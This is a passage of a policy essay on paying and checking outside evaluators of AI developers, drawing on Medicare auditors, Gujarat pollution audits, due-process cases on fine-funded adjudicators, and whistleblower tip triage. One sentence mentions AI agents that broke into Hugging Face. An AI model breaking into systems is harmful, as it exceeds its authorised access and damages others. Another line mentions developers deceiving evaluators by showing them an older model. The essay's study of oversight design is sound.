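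These savings are large even if the estimate is inaccurate. The contractors received a share of recovered payments but nothing for the care they deterred, so their earnings did not match what they achieved. They kept earning these payments as hospitals became more careful, at least at first. Providers submit enormous numbers of claims, and the contractors could look back over about three years of them. An inspector of a few AI developers would have no such stock of old cases.

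To discourage weak findings, Medicare makes contractors return their fee if a provider wins on appeal. The rule works only to the extent that providers appeal weak findings and win. Suppose a contractor with a 10 percent fee wrongly rejects a $10,000 claim. If hospitals appeal 40 percent of such rejections and win 70 percent of their appeals, the contractor keeps the fee 72 percent of the time, so a wrong rejection earns it $720 on average. Hospitals filed many appeals, which contributed to a backlog so long that in 2014 Medicare offered to settle many of their claims for 68 percent of the disputed amount.

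An AI developer facing a large fine would appeal almost everything, so a repayment rule would deter false findings more strongly in AI than in Medicare. It would also discourage contractors from taking cases where the law was unclear or the evidence was hard to explain. They would do better to report that documents were missing, a finding no appeal could overturn.

Medicare also pays the contractors for finding underpayments, money it owes hospitals. A contractor who earns the same rate for underpayments as for overpayments has less reason to favor either finding when a claim is ambiguous. AI inspections have no obvious equivalent, because nobody recovers money when a developer turns out to be safer than it claimed.

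### Auditors chosen and paid by the factories they inspected

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high potential for pollution to submit an independent environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air emissions and waste water, and sent the results to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement.

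Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, because factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. The existing rules looked strict. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

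The sample contained 473 factories, and a random draw put about half of them under the new arrangement, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits backchecks.
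4. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked factories that still paid their own auditors. For suspended particles, a dangerous air pollutant, those auditors reported 7 percent of factories over the legal limit, while the engineers' backchecks found 59 percent over it. The auditors also reported 73 percent of factories just under the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), but the backchecks found only 19 percent there. An auditor who makes up a number has good reason to choose one in that range, because the factory then passes without looking suspiciously clean.

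Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings at these factories falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time also reported more violations at the factories where they received the pooled fee, so it is unlikely that the new arrangement had simply attracted more honest people. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new arrangement reported that 39 percent of factories were just under the limit for suspended particles, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks.

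About six months after the last audits, factories under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few factories in the comparison group with very high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for thinking those readings were genuine, but the smaller figure is a reason for caution about the size of the effect.

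Accurate audits could change the factories' behaviour because the regulator was willing to act on evidence. It had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the sampled factories in the year before the study. An accurate audit would give an AI developer much less reason to change its behaviour if the worst consequence were California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because all the factories in the new arrangement received the whole package. Reported pollution at those factories rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They also explain why one part might fail without the others. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked his work. If factories could choose their auditors, a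 reputation for leniency would attract business, and backchecks would have to outweigh that incentive. An auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples would still have a reason to make up the results.

Gujarat's regulator adopted several parts of the scheme in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines required auditors to be randomly assigned, and J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that their work would be double-checked. The regulator also adopted a predetermined fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

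### Why deterrence removes a bounty

Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants with standard methods, but AI inspectors often have to develop new tests, hire scarce specialists and repeat this work when a more capable model appears. Their pay therefore has to make it worthwhile both to become good at the job and to report honestly.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which each private inspector chooses whether to invest in good tools and staff. Inspectors who invest detect unsafe behaviour with probability 0.6, and those who don't never detect it. Before any government payment, inspectors who invest lose 1 unit of money and the others break even. The government cannot tell in advance which inspectors have invested, and it can offer either a bounty of 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company or a vigilant payment of 1.2 units.

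Companies see how capable their inspector is before they decide whether to develop AI safely. Unsafe development is faster but risks a disaster. A company may be safe always, never, or only under a capable inspector, and the last case is the most important. The table gives the inspectors' average earnings in each case, using the model's formulas.

| How companies behave | Bounty, capable inspector | Bounty, weak inspector | Vigilant payment, capable inspector | Vigilant payment, weak inspector |
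|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a capable inspector | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the last row, a capable inspector makes her companies behave safely, so she catches nobody and earns no bounty. She loses 1 unit despite preventing harm, while a weak inspector breaks even. Inspectors therefore stop investing in their capability, and the companies become unsafe again.

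A larger bounty does not solve this problem. If companies were never safe, a bounty of 3 units would earn a capable inspector 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 units on average, so investing would be profitable at first. But once companies noticed how capable she was and became safe, she would have no violations to report and would again lose 1 unit, even if the bounty were 30.

Under vigilant payment, the capable inspector in the last row keeps her fee and earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. A weak inspector's companies are unsafe, and when the government discovers that he missed this, he has to return the fee and earns 0. So investing is worthwhile if the fee exceeds the extra cost of good inspection.

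The other two rows show the limits of vigilant payment. If companies are always safe, a weak inspector earns 1.2 and a capable one only 0.2, so inspectors gain by letting their skills lapse. Companies can then start acting unsafely again. If companies are never safe, even a capable inspector usually loses the fee. The −0.57 is 1.2 times 0.36, the chance of catching both of two competing companies, minus 1. In simulations of 50 inspectors and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers, many but not all inspectors became capable under vigilant payment, and almost none did under the bounty.

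*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the same work, adds that combining the two schemes weakens the vigilant payment. An authority that paid its inspectors a bonus for each violation to encourage them could therefore make them less effective at preventing violations.

This result does not apply to whistleblower awards in the same way. Payment per finding fails in the model because inspectors must invest before they find anything, but an engineer can notice that a test is missing without such an investment. If the prospect of her report makes the company run the test, she earns no award, but she keeps her job and can still report the next violation.

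Bounties for faults in a developer's own product differ from the bounty in the model for another reason. The developer offers them itself and usually suffers no penalty when someone finds a fault, so it has less reason to hide unsafe behaviour from the finders. That could change if a regulator started punishing developers based on bounty results. Bova warns that the programme would then resemble the bounty in the model.

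### Hidden quality and undiscovered misses

The case against bounties depends heavily on companies being able to judge their inspectors. If they can't, and a share u of companies is unsafe whoever inspects them, a capable inspector offered a bounty of B earns 0.6Bu − 1 on average. With a bounty of 3 units, she breaks even if about 56 percent of companies are unsafe. With a bounty of 10 units, she breaks even if about 17 percent are. A large bounty could therefore keep some capable inspectors in business, but only while a fair number of companies remained unsafe.

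AI developers can probably judge their inspectors fairly well. They see how many people an inspector sends, which versions of a model she asks to test and how long she spends testing them. They also learn from one another, since the same few organisations test several developers' models. Unannounced repeat tests by a second team would make the quality of inspection harder to predict, much as the backchecks did in Gujarat.

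Vigilant payment depends on a different assumption, that the government discovers the inspectors' misses. Let m be the chance that it discovers one. A weak inspector whose companies are unsafe then keeps a fee of g with probability 1 − m, and earns (1 − m)g. A capable one earns g − 1. Being capable pays better only if

mg > 1.

With the model's fee of 1.2 units, the government must discover more than 83 percent of misses. If it discovers only 20 percent, the fee must exceed 5 units, which is five times the extra cost of a good inspection. A government that could discover five out of six misses through its own tests would hardly need to hire inspectors. It may spend less on discovering a miss when an accident reveals the fault, but for the most dangerous systems that would be too late.

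The authority could add a penalty instead of raising the fee. With a 20 percent chance of discovery and a fee of 1.2 units, an inspector who missed a violation would have to return the fee and pay at least another 3.8 units. Few small non-profits could take that risk. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that private inspectors might not want to join a scheme in which one miss could ruin them.

The model also leaves out false alarms. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a safeguard has failed. Under vigilant payment, she risks her fee if she approves the safeguard and loses nothing if she reports a failure. This gives her a reason to report a failure whenever she is unsure, so a scheme designed to avoid paying per finding could create a similar bias. The authority could counter this by also taking back the fee when a repeat test clearly disproves a reported failure. Gujarat's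 accuracy bonus had an advantage here, because auditors could earn the full amount whether a factory was clean or dirty.

The small number of companies developing the most advanced AI models is a further problem. In the peer-reviewed version, reducing the number of AI companies to about 10 weakened the benefits of paying inspectors, and that number seems closer to reality than the larger one. Reducing the number of inspectors from 50 to 10 made no difference.

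In the paper's model, salaried government inspectors would deter more unsafe behaviour than either scheme if they were as capable as the best private inspectors, because they would never stop investing. Bova and colleagues still prefer private inspectors with vigilant payments, since a government inspector would also slow down companies whose work carried little risk. They concede that this overregulation is no longer an important concern when unsafe AI does great harm to outsiders. That is a reason to prefer government inspection for AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon, provided that the government can recruit people with the necessary skills.

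### Who selects and pays AI evaluators

So far, developers have done much of the technical testing of AI systems themselves, but outside organisations have tested some of the leading models. METR, for example, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that depends on a developer for access may still worry about losing it after a harsh report.

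Companies' own promises are likely to create more of this work. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could see internal systems that public tests don't reach, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. But she would work every day with the people she had to judge, and the company could end a voluntary arrangement if it disliked her findings.

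Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same incentives that Gujarat's auditors had before the experiment. Requiring them to report to the government would not be enough, because Gujarat's auditors had to send their results to the regulator and still filed false readings.

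California legislators have proposed a public register of AI auditors. A register could exclude people who lacked the necessary skills and help the state track complaints about registered auditors. But certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. If developers could choose any registered auditor, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

It would be better for the authority to choose the evaluator and pay it from a compulsory pool. Random assignment needs adjusting, because only a few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and they may not be the best at testing cyberattacks. The authority could group evaluators by speciality and draw at random within each group. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein and Gandhi (2024) use auditing regimes in nine other cases to ask which parts of this work governments should do themselves.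 Where only one outside group has the necessary skills, a government team may be the only way to avoid depending on it.

The cost need not be prohibitive. Suppose six developers each release four models a year that need a full evaluation, and each evaluation costs $2 million. The evaluations would cost $48 million a year, and repeating 20 percent of them would bring the total to $57.6 million, or $9.6 million per developer. That is about 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $5 billion. The fee must cover computing time and staff, or evaluators will save money by running fewer tests, as Gujarat's auditors probably did.

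Repeating 20 percent of the evaluations would not be enough. An auditor in Gujarat took many readings a year, so checks were likely to catch one who habitually made them up. An AI evaluator who wrote only four reports a year and falsified them all would have a 41 percent chance of escaping every check. If the authority repeated half of the evaluations, her chance would fall to about 6 percent. It would make sense to repeat every evaluation of the most dangerous capabilities, with the number of runs fixed in advance.

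The authority could pay most of the fee when the evaluator finishes and hold back the rest for a year. The evaluator would lose the rest if evidence showed that she had missed a fault that the agreed tests should have revealed. Only the amount held back affects her decision to spend more on a good evaluation. If a good evaluation costs $500,000 more than a weak one and the authority discovers half of all misses, that amount has to exceed $1 million. Whether she receives it should not depend on whether an accident happened, since a careful evaluator can miss a fault that nobody knew how to test for.

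Whistleblower awards could help the authority discover those misses. An engineer may know that her company showed the evaluator an older model or switched off a troublesome feature before the test. If an award persuades her to report this, the authority learns about both the company's deception and the evaluator's mistake. It would then have to decide whether a careful evaluator should have noticed the deception, because punishing evaluators for being deceived would discourage others from taking the work.

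Even an evaluator on a fixed fee may exaggerate a weak result to build a reputation that attracts funding, if journalists and donors focus mainly on organisations that find alarming behaviour. Bova and colleagues warn against rating inspectors by how much unsafe behaviour they detect. An authority could instead publish how often each evaluator's results agreed with repeat tests, including cases where the evaluator correctly found nothing wrong.

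Developers may also reward friendly evaluators later, for instance by offering them jobs. The people best qualified to inspect a model are often the people developers most want to hire. If releasing a model a month earlier would earn a company $50 million, it could easily offer an evaluator more than the $1 million she had at risk. A waiting period before evaluators could work for companies they had inspected would make such deals harder. It would also discourage some experts from becoming evaluators, so the authority might have to pay them more.

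## Keeping award money away from those who rule on the case

Repeat tests can catch an evaluator who exaggerates, but a wrong ruling stands unless the company appeals and wins. Whoever decides whether the engineer's company broke the law should therefore gain nothing from the decision. This can be hard to arrange because the adjudicator may work for whoever receives the fine. For about a century, American courts have been deciding how large a stake in the outcome disqualifies an adjudicator. They apply the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which entitles people to an impartial tribunal before a government takes their liberty or property.

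### A village court and a federal agency

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), which concerned a village that made money from Prohibition fines. The mayor of North College Hill, which had 1,104 residents, could try liquor cases from anywhere in a county of more than half a million people. He sat without a jury, and higher courts had little power to overturn his view of the evidence. The state and the village split each fine equally, and the village paid part of its half to the detectives and the prosecutor. The mayor received his costs, $12 in Tumey's case, only if he convicted the defendant. In less than eight months of 1923 he earned $696.35 this way, on top of his salary.

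The mayor fined Tumey $100 for possessing liquor and ordered him to jail until he paid. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction for two reasons. The mayor received $12 in costs from the conviction, and he was also responsible for the village's finances and had said he would keep the liquor court going only if the village needed the money. He earned the same costs whether he imposed the largest fine or the smallest, as Ohio's lawyers argued, but he earned them only if he convicted.

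The Court asked whether the arrangement offered a "possible temptation to the average man as a judge". Tumey did not have to prove that this mayor had given in to the temptation. But some interests are too small to count. If a city of 10,000 taxpayers collects a $20 fine, a judge who pays taxes there gains a fifth of a cent.

An interest can also be too remote to disqualify a judge. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction by a mayor whose salary was the same whether he convicted or acquitted. He was one of five city commissioners, and a city manager shared the executive work with them.

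In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a village's dependence on fines was enough to make its mayor unfit to judge, even though he received no share of the fines he imposed. The mayor ran the village, and his court supplied between 37 and 51 percent of its revenue from 1964 to 1968. The police chief testified that he charged people under village ordinances whenever he could, rather than under state law, where the fines went to the county.

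The Supreme Court rejected the village's argument that defendants were protected because they could ask for a biased mayor to be removed from the case, or have a completely new trial in a county court. A defendant might have to show that the mayor was prejudiced in his case, and the possibility of a second trial did not make the mayor any less eager to convict in the first. Two dissenting justices would not assume that mayors would break their oaths, and preferred to judge each case separately. They were probably right that many mayors were fair, but bias is hard to prove case by case because a judge who convicts for money rarely leaves evidence of it.

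The Court was more lenient in *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980). Labor Department investigators had found more than 150 child-labour violations at restaurants managed by the company Jerrico. A regional official set the penalty at $103,000, including $84,500 because he thought the violations were wilful. An administrative law judge, who hears disputes within an agency, agreed that Jerrico had broken the law, but not wilfully, and reduced the penalty to $18,500. Jerrico then argued that the official was biased because the law returned such penalties to his agency to cover its enforcement costs.

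The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The official acted as a prosecutor, and the judge who reviewed his decision had a separate budget. The official's salary was fixed. Penalties came to less than 1 percent of the agency's budget, and each year the agency returned more unspent money to the Treasury than it had collected in penalties. Its national office decided where the penalties went. In the one year it shared them with the regions, it divided them according to what each had spent on enforcement, so an inflated penalty would have gained the official's office nothing.

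This reasoning is sound for the facts of the case, but it relies on somebody contesting the penalty. The judge cut Jerrico's penalty by 82 percent, but the company would have owed the full $103,000 if it had not objected within 15 days.

### Two recent cases

Albuquerque seized cars from people suspected of drunk driving who had a previous arrest, summons or conviction for it. When a car owner named Harjo challenged the programme, a federal court in New Mexico at first saw no unconstitutional incentive in its funding, because on paper the city council controlled its budget. But the evidence showed that in practice the council set the budget by predicting how much the programme would raise, and approved any overspending afterwards as long as the money was there. Forfeitures, settlements and fees supplied 87 percent of the programme's revenue between 2009 and 2016. In one year, it spent $3.3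 million of accumulated surplus on police vehicles and an educational building.

In 2018 the court ruled that the programme's prosecutors had an unconstitutional incentive, even though their salaries did not depend on how much they raised. *Marshall* therefore does not permit prosecutors to have every kind of financial interest. The 2018 ruling also shows why someone designing an award scheme should read an agency's accounts as well as its statute.

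The Fifth Circuit's *Cain v. White* (2019) concerned criminal court judges in New Orleans who controlled a fund that got about a quarter of its money from fines and fees. They could not use it to raise their salaries, but it provided each of them with $250,000 a year for staff and paid for conferences, office supplies and coffee. When collections fell, the court left jobs unfilled, and the judges tried to collect more. The same judges decided whether people who owed the money could afford to pay it. The six plaintiffs had each spent between six days and two weeks in jail for not paying.

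The judges argued that an average judge can resist temptations that might sway an average man. The Fifth Circuit found no support for this distinction in earlier cases and ruled against the judges, though it stressed that the result depended on the particular facts. In *Caliste v. Cantrell*, also decided in 2019, it reached a similar conclusion about a magistrate judge who set bail, because fees on bail bonds helped to fund his court.

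### How large, how direct, and who decides

| Case | Money that depended on the outcome | Who had the interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tumey* | $12 for each conviction, and village revenue | A mayor acting as judge | Unconstitutional |
| *Dugan* | City funds, but not the mayor's salary | A mayor with little executive power | Allowed |
| *Ward* | 37 to 51 percent of village revenue | A mayor acting as judge | Unconstitutional |
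| *Marshall* | Less than 1 percent of an agency's budget | An official acting as prosecutor | Allowed |
| Albuquerque | Most of the programme's revenue | City prosecutors | Unconstitutional |
| *Cain* | About a quarter of a court fund | Judges who controlled the fund | Unconstitutional |

The size of the financial interest depends on which budget is used to measure it. A $500,000 fine is 0.5 percent of a $100 million agency budget, but half the $1 million budget of a unit that brings the case and keeps the money. The courts have set no percentage above which an interest becomes too large, so a designer would be unwise to aim for just below a quarter of the budget.

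A financial interest is less direct if someone else can withhold the money. The national office had that power in *Marshall*. The council had it in Albuquerque but did not use it, so the programme could rely on spending what it raised.

The rules are strictest for whoever decides that a violation occurred. That may officially be a judge, but a company may settle with the prosecutor before it ever sees one. A company that expects to spend $3 million on a hearing may accept a $2 million penalty even if it is innocent. The prosecutor's financial interest then matters almost as much as a judge's would.

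### Where the fines go

An award fund can create these interests even if nobody earns a commission. The table shows how money moves through three existing American funds and the one in the chips bill. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives markets and has an award programme much like the SEC's.

| Fund | What goes in | What it pays for besides awards | What happens to the rest |
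|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Investor Protection Fund | Sanctions not distributed to victims, unless the balance exceeds $300 million | Some work of the inspector general | Stays in the fund |
| CFTC Customer Protection Fund | Sanctions not distributed to victims, unless the balance exceeds $100 million | The whistleblower office and customer education | Stays in the fund |
| Justice Department Assets Forfeiture Fund | Forfeited cash and the proceeds of forfeited property | Seizing and storing property, some investigative costs, and shares for police forces that helped | Stays available unless Congress takes it back |
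| Export Compliance Accountability Fund (proposed) | Fines from cases that depend on a whistleblower's information | Investigating reports, running the programme and, after awards, general enforcement | Goes to the Treasury each year, except money for outstanding awards |

In October 2021 the CFTC awarded nearly $200 million to one informant, about twice the balance at which its fund stops taking in money from new sanctions. Part of the award was for cases brought by another American regulator and a foreign one, so the CFTC owed a percentage of some money it had not collected. The fund had also covered the whistleblower office's salaries, so one large award could have left the office unable to pay its staff. In July 2021 Congress had created a separate account for the office's expenses.

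The fund in the chips bill has the opposite weakness, because it lets the agency spend what it collects. If an informant's report led to a $20 million fine, the U.S. Senate's text would put the whole sum in the fund and allow an award of $2 million to $6 million. The Secretary of Commerce could use the rest to investigate other whistleblower reports and, once the programme had paid all outstanding awards, to enforce export controls generally. Any surplus would go to the Treasury at year's end, which is a useful limit but also gives the department a reason to spend the money before then.

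IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* warns that this could lead BIS, the department's export-control bureau, to pursue unjust penalties. Since 2011, annual export penalties have ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion, with a median of $29 million. The median is about 15 percent of BIS's fiscal 2025 budget of $191 million, far above the share in *Marshall*. The true share would probably be lower, because only fines from whistleblower cases would enter the fund, and IAPS believes criminal penalties might be excluded.

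IAPS would let the fund pay only for awards and the programme's core functions. This would remove most of the incentive, since those functions cost little compared with the penalties that BIS already collects. But the core functions include investigating whistleblower reports, so the investigators would still depend on fines from whistleblower cases. Congress could avoid this by paying them out of the ordinary budget.

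### An agency that needs fines and one that avoids awards

Two agencies might handle the engineer's report, with its possible $20 million fine and award of $2 million to $6 million, very differently.

The first agency spends $40 million a year on staff. Congress provides $30 million, and the agency keeps the fines it collects to cover the rest. If it clears the company and has no other large case, it will be $10 million short and may have to dismiss 50 people who cost $200,000 each. If it finds a violation, it will have at least $14 million left after the award and can keep all its staff.

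Congress funds all of the second agency's staff except the whistleblower office, and the agency sends its fines to the Treasury. It pays awards from an older fund that holds $8 million and must also cover the whistleblower office's costs of $4 million a year. Paying the engineer $6 million would leave the office $2 million short. Paying her $2 million would leave $2 million to spare, and refusing her claim would leave $4 million.

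The first agency is biased towards finding a violation and the second towards underpaying the person who reported it. These biases do not cancel out, because the first affects the ruling and the second affects only the payment that follows. An agency can have both. Under the chips bill, BIS would have $4 million more to spend on enforcement if it paid the informant 10 percent of a $20 million fine instead of 30 percent.

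### Separating the money from the decisions

To solve the first agency's problem, Congress should fund the agency's salaries and investigations from a budget set without counting on fines, and send all fines to the Treasury. It also should not cut that budget after a year of large fines, as local governments cut the budgets of police forces that kept seized property, because the agency may then come to depend on fines again.

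For the second agency, the Treasury could set aside enough of each fine to pay the largest possible award. When the engineer's company paid its $20 million fine, $6 million would go into an account that could be used only for her award, and the Treasury would take the other $14 million immediately. If she received $2 million, the Treasury would then take the remaining $4 million. The agency would save nothing by refusing her, and the account would always have enough to cover her award.

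But this arrangement is awkward when the fine is meant for victims, because the whistleblower's award would come out of their compensation. The SEC's fund can pay the award with money from earlier sanctions instead, which is a good reason to have a fund. A legislature could get the same result with a standing appropriation, which lets the Treasury pay awards without a new vote each year. The legislature would need a standing appropriation anyway for awards based on fines that another authority had collected, as in the CFTC case.

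The people who decide whether the company broke the law should not also decide how much the engineer receives. If prosecutors set her award, they could give more to a witness who supported their theory and less to one who told them about a weakness in it. The award team will still need to know how much she helped. Investigators could explain this in a written statement, which she should be able to read and reply to.

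The award team should also wait until the ruling is final. If it had already approved $6 million, an adjudicator at the same agency would have to embarrass colleagues to clear the company. The Justice Department's WHIP programme, which can pay before any ruling, lacks this safeguard. Waiting is hard on the engineer, since appeals can take years and she may have lost her job. Protection against retaliation can give her back pay in the meantime, whether or not her accusation succeeds.

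Recusal, in which an adjudicator with a personal interest steps aside, suits an adjudicator who owns shares in a rival developer or is seeking a job with the accused company. It can't help when the whole agency needs the money from the fine, because the replacement would have the same interest.

Both the company and the engineer should be able to appeal to a body outside the agency. The company's appeal should cover the facts as well as the law, unlike the limited review in *Tumey*. The engineer should be able to challenge the amount of an award as well as a refusal to pay one, which goes further than the SEC's rules. The chips bill provides for neither appeal, even though the same Secretary judges whether a report is credible, investigates it and sets the award.

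### An AI regulator

An AI authority would probably collect few fines, and their sizes would vary enormously. A $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53, would be 2 percent of a $50 million annual budget. But the EU's maximum for a company with $5 billion in turnover is $150 million, which would fund the same authority for three years. Letting the authority keep its fines might therefore look harmless for years and then distort its most important case.

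In *Marshall*, the Court considered only whether the penalties made officials too zealous in general. It left open whether the rule would be different if an interest led them to prosecute particular people. If an authority oversees only six developers, general zeal would almost certainly mean zeal against a particular developer, so the safest rule would be for the authority to keep none of the money.

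In the engineer's case, salaried investigators would gather the evidence, and a court would decide whether the company was required to run the test and skipped it. California already requires its Attorney General to sue for SB 53 fines, so a judge outside the enforcement agency makes that decision. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission impose fines itself, subject to review by the Court of Justice, so separating the investigators from those who decide would be more important there.

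A new authority with 20 employees might be too small to staff three separate teams, but it could borrow adjudicators from an existing tribunal and leave awards to an office that already handles them for other agencies. Both would have to learn something about AI, but that seems a smaller problem than letting the people who built the case also judge it.

### Awards paid by donors or developers

A foundation might offer to supplement awards where fines are too low to persuade anyone to report. If a court decides whether a violation occurred, the donor's views about AI can do little to bias the ruling. But a foundation that has to raise money every year may need successful cases to show its supporters, much as Monroeville needed fines. If it also paid the evaluators who testified, that need could influence their testimony. A donor could avoid most of these conflicts by giving the whole sum in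 advance to trustees who have no part in the case and apply published rules. The trustees should also keep the total award in each case below the fine, so that nobody profits by staging a violation.

Developers could fund a pool instead. Suppose six of them each paid in $5 million. If they could reclaim unspent money in equal shares, refusing one award of $8.4 million would save each developer $1.4 million. They would save nothing if unspent money stayed in the pool and didn't reduce their later contributions. Even then, developers should have no say over who rules on a case or sets an award, because the accused developer would want the claim to fail and its competitors might want it to succeed.

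The Constitution may not prevent contributors from gaining influence in other ways. According to a petition published by the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, a Fifth Circuit panel upheld the dismissal of a judicial bias claim because it found that a company's campaign contributions did not create a due-process problem. The petition argues that the panel misunderstood the claim and ignored how the system worked in practice. A law creating an industry pool could avoid such disputes by barring contributors from giving money, including campaign contributions, to anyone who rules on their cases.

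## Sorting true reports from false ones when filing can pay

Even if nobody who rules on the engineer's case has a stake in it, her report first has to reach an investigator. That depends on triage, the initial sorting of reports into those to investigate and those to drop. Awards make triage harder because they also attract people with nothing to report, who can now have software write a long, convincing report in minutes.

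### What the SEC's tip counts show

The SEC awarded more than $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). It received about 24,980 tips that year, but Mondaq reports that two people sent more than 14,000 of them. The same two people had sent nearly 7,000 the year before.

The same two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025, when it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Excluding theirs, the number of tips rose by more than a third in a year, from about 11,000 to about 15,000. In fiscal 2026 the SEC received about 26,000 tips and gave awards to 65 people, the most since fiscal 2023, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

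The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous award claims. It barred one person in fiscal 2024, according to Carlton Fields, and five in fiscal 2025. But people file award claims only after a case has succeeded, so this rule does not stop someone who sends thousands of tips and never claims an award.

A tip that earned nothing may still be true. The SEC filed 235 stand-alone enforcement actions in fiscal 2026. Even if each had come from a different tip, that would be fewer than 1 percent of the tips it received that year. A true tip may concern a violation too small to pass the $1 million threshold, or one that the SEC already knows about or lacks the staff to pursue. The SEC denied awards to 275 people in fiscal 2025, and some of them may well have told the truth, since the agency refuses claims when its investigators never received the information or did not use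 it.

In November 2026, Jarvis (2026) reported that whistleblower lawyers saw AI causing a surge of tips, some of which might eventually produce "compelling" cases. But the SEC's total for fiscal 2026 was slightly lower than the year before. The increase may have started later or reached law firms first, or the two mass filers may have sent fewer tips while other people sent more.

### How awards can overwhelm triage

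Suppose an AI authority receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 20 are true and 980 are false. Its triage passes 90 percent of the true reports and 5 percent of the false ones. Investigators then get 18 true reports and 49 false ones, so about 27 percent of the reports they investigate are true.

The authority then introduces awards, which double the number of true reports to 40 and multiply the false ones by ten, to 9,800. With the same triage, investigators get 36 true reports and 490 false ones, so only 7 percent of the reports they investigate are true.

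Triage multiplies the odds that a report is true by *t*/*f*, where *t* is the share of true reports that it passes (here 90 percent) and *f* is the share of false ones (5 percent). The multiplier is therefore 18. Triage raises the odds from 1:49 to 18:49 without awards, a probability of 27 percent, but only from 1:245 to 18:245 with them, or 7 percent. To get back to 27 percent, staff would have to pass 1 percent of false reports instead of 5, while still passing 90 percent of true ones.

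The authority also needs staff to handle the extra reports. Suppose that reading a report takes two hours, investigating one takes 400 hours, and each employee works 1,600 hours a year. The authority would need 18 employees without awards and 144 with them.

If it still had only 18, they would spend more than two-thirds of their time reading. They could investigate about 23 of the 526 reports that passed triage. The awards would have doubled the number of true reports, but on average fewer than two of the true reports would be investigated, down from 18.

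A second review could cut the number of employees the authority needs from 144 to about 38. If staff spent two days on each of the 526 reports and passed 90 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones, about 32 true reports and 49 false ones would remain. This works only if the second reviewers look at something new, such as records the developer has already filed, because people who reread the same text tend to repeat the same mistakes.

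The SEC has far fewer people for this work than the example suggests it needs. Beri and Baker, citing the law professor Alexander Platt, put the team that sorts its tips at 30 to 50 employees. With 27,000 tips a year, each employee would have about two or three hours per tip, even doing nothing else. Whistleblower tips are also only part of the 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals the agency received in fiscal 2025, according to National Law Review's *United States- New Sheriff, New Stats* (2026).

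Poor triage also raises costs for innocent companies. In the example, the number of mistaken investigations rises from 49 to 490. If the authority oversaw six developers, each would face about 82 a year. At $200,000 per investigation for lawyers and staff time, the total cost to developers would rise from $9.8 million to $98 million. The SEC (2026) reports that in fiscal 2025 it closed 1,095 matters after investigating possible violations and filed 456 enforcement actions. Some companies in the closed matters may have broken the law, so the figure is not a count of false accusations, but it suggests how many investigations end without a case.

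Beri and Baker argue that compliance depends on how often false reports succeed, not on how many people file them. If an authority eventually clears every innocent company, companies still gain by obeying the law. This is a good answer to the fear that awards will lead to false findings. But an authority that spends its time clearing innocent companies will catch fewer guilty ones, which also weakens deterrence.

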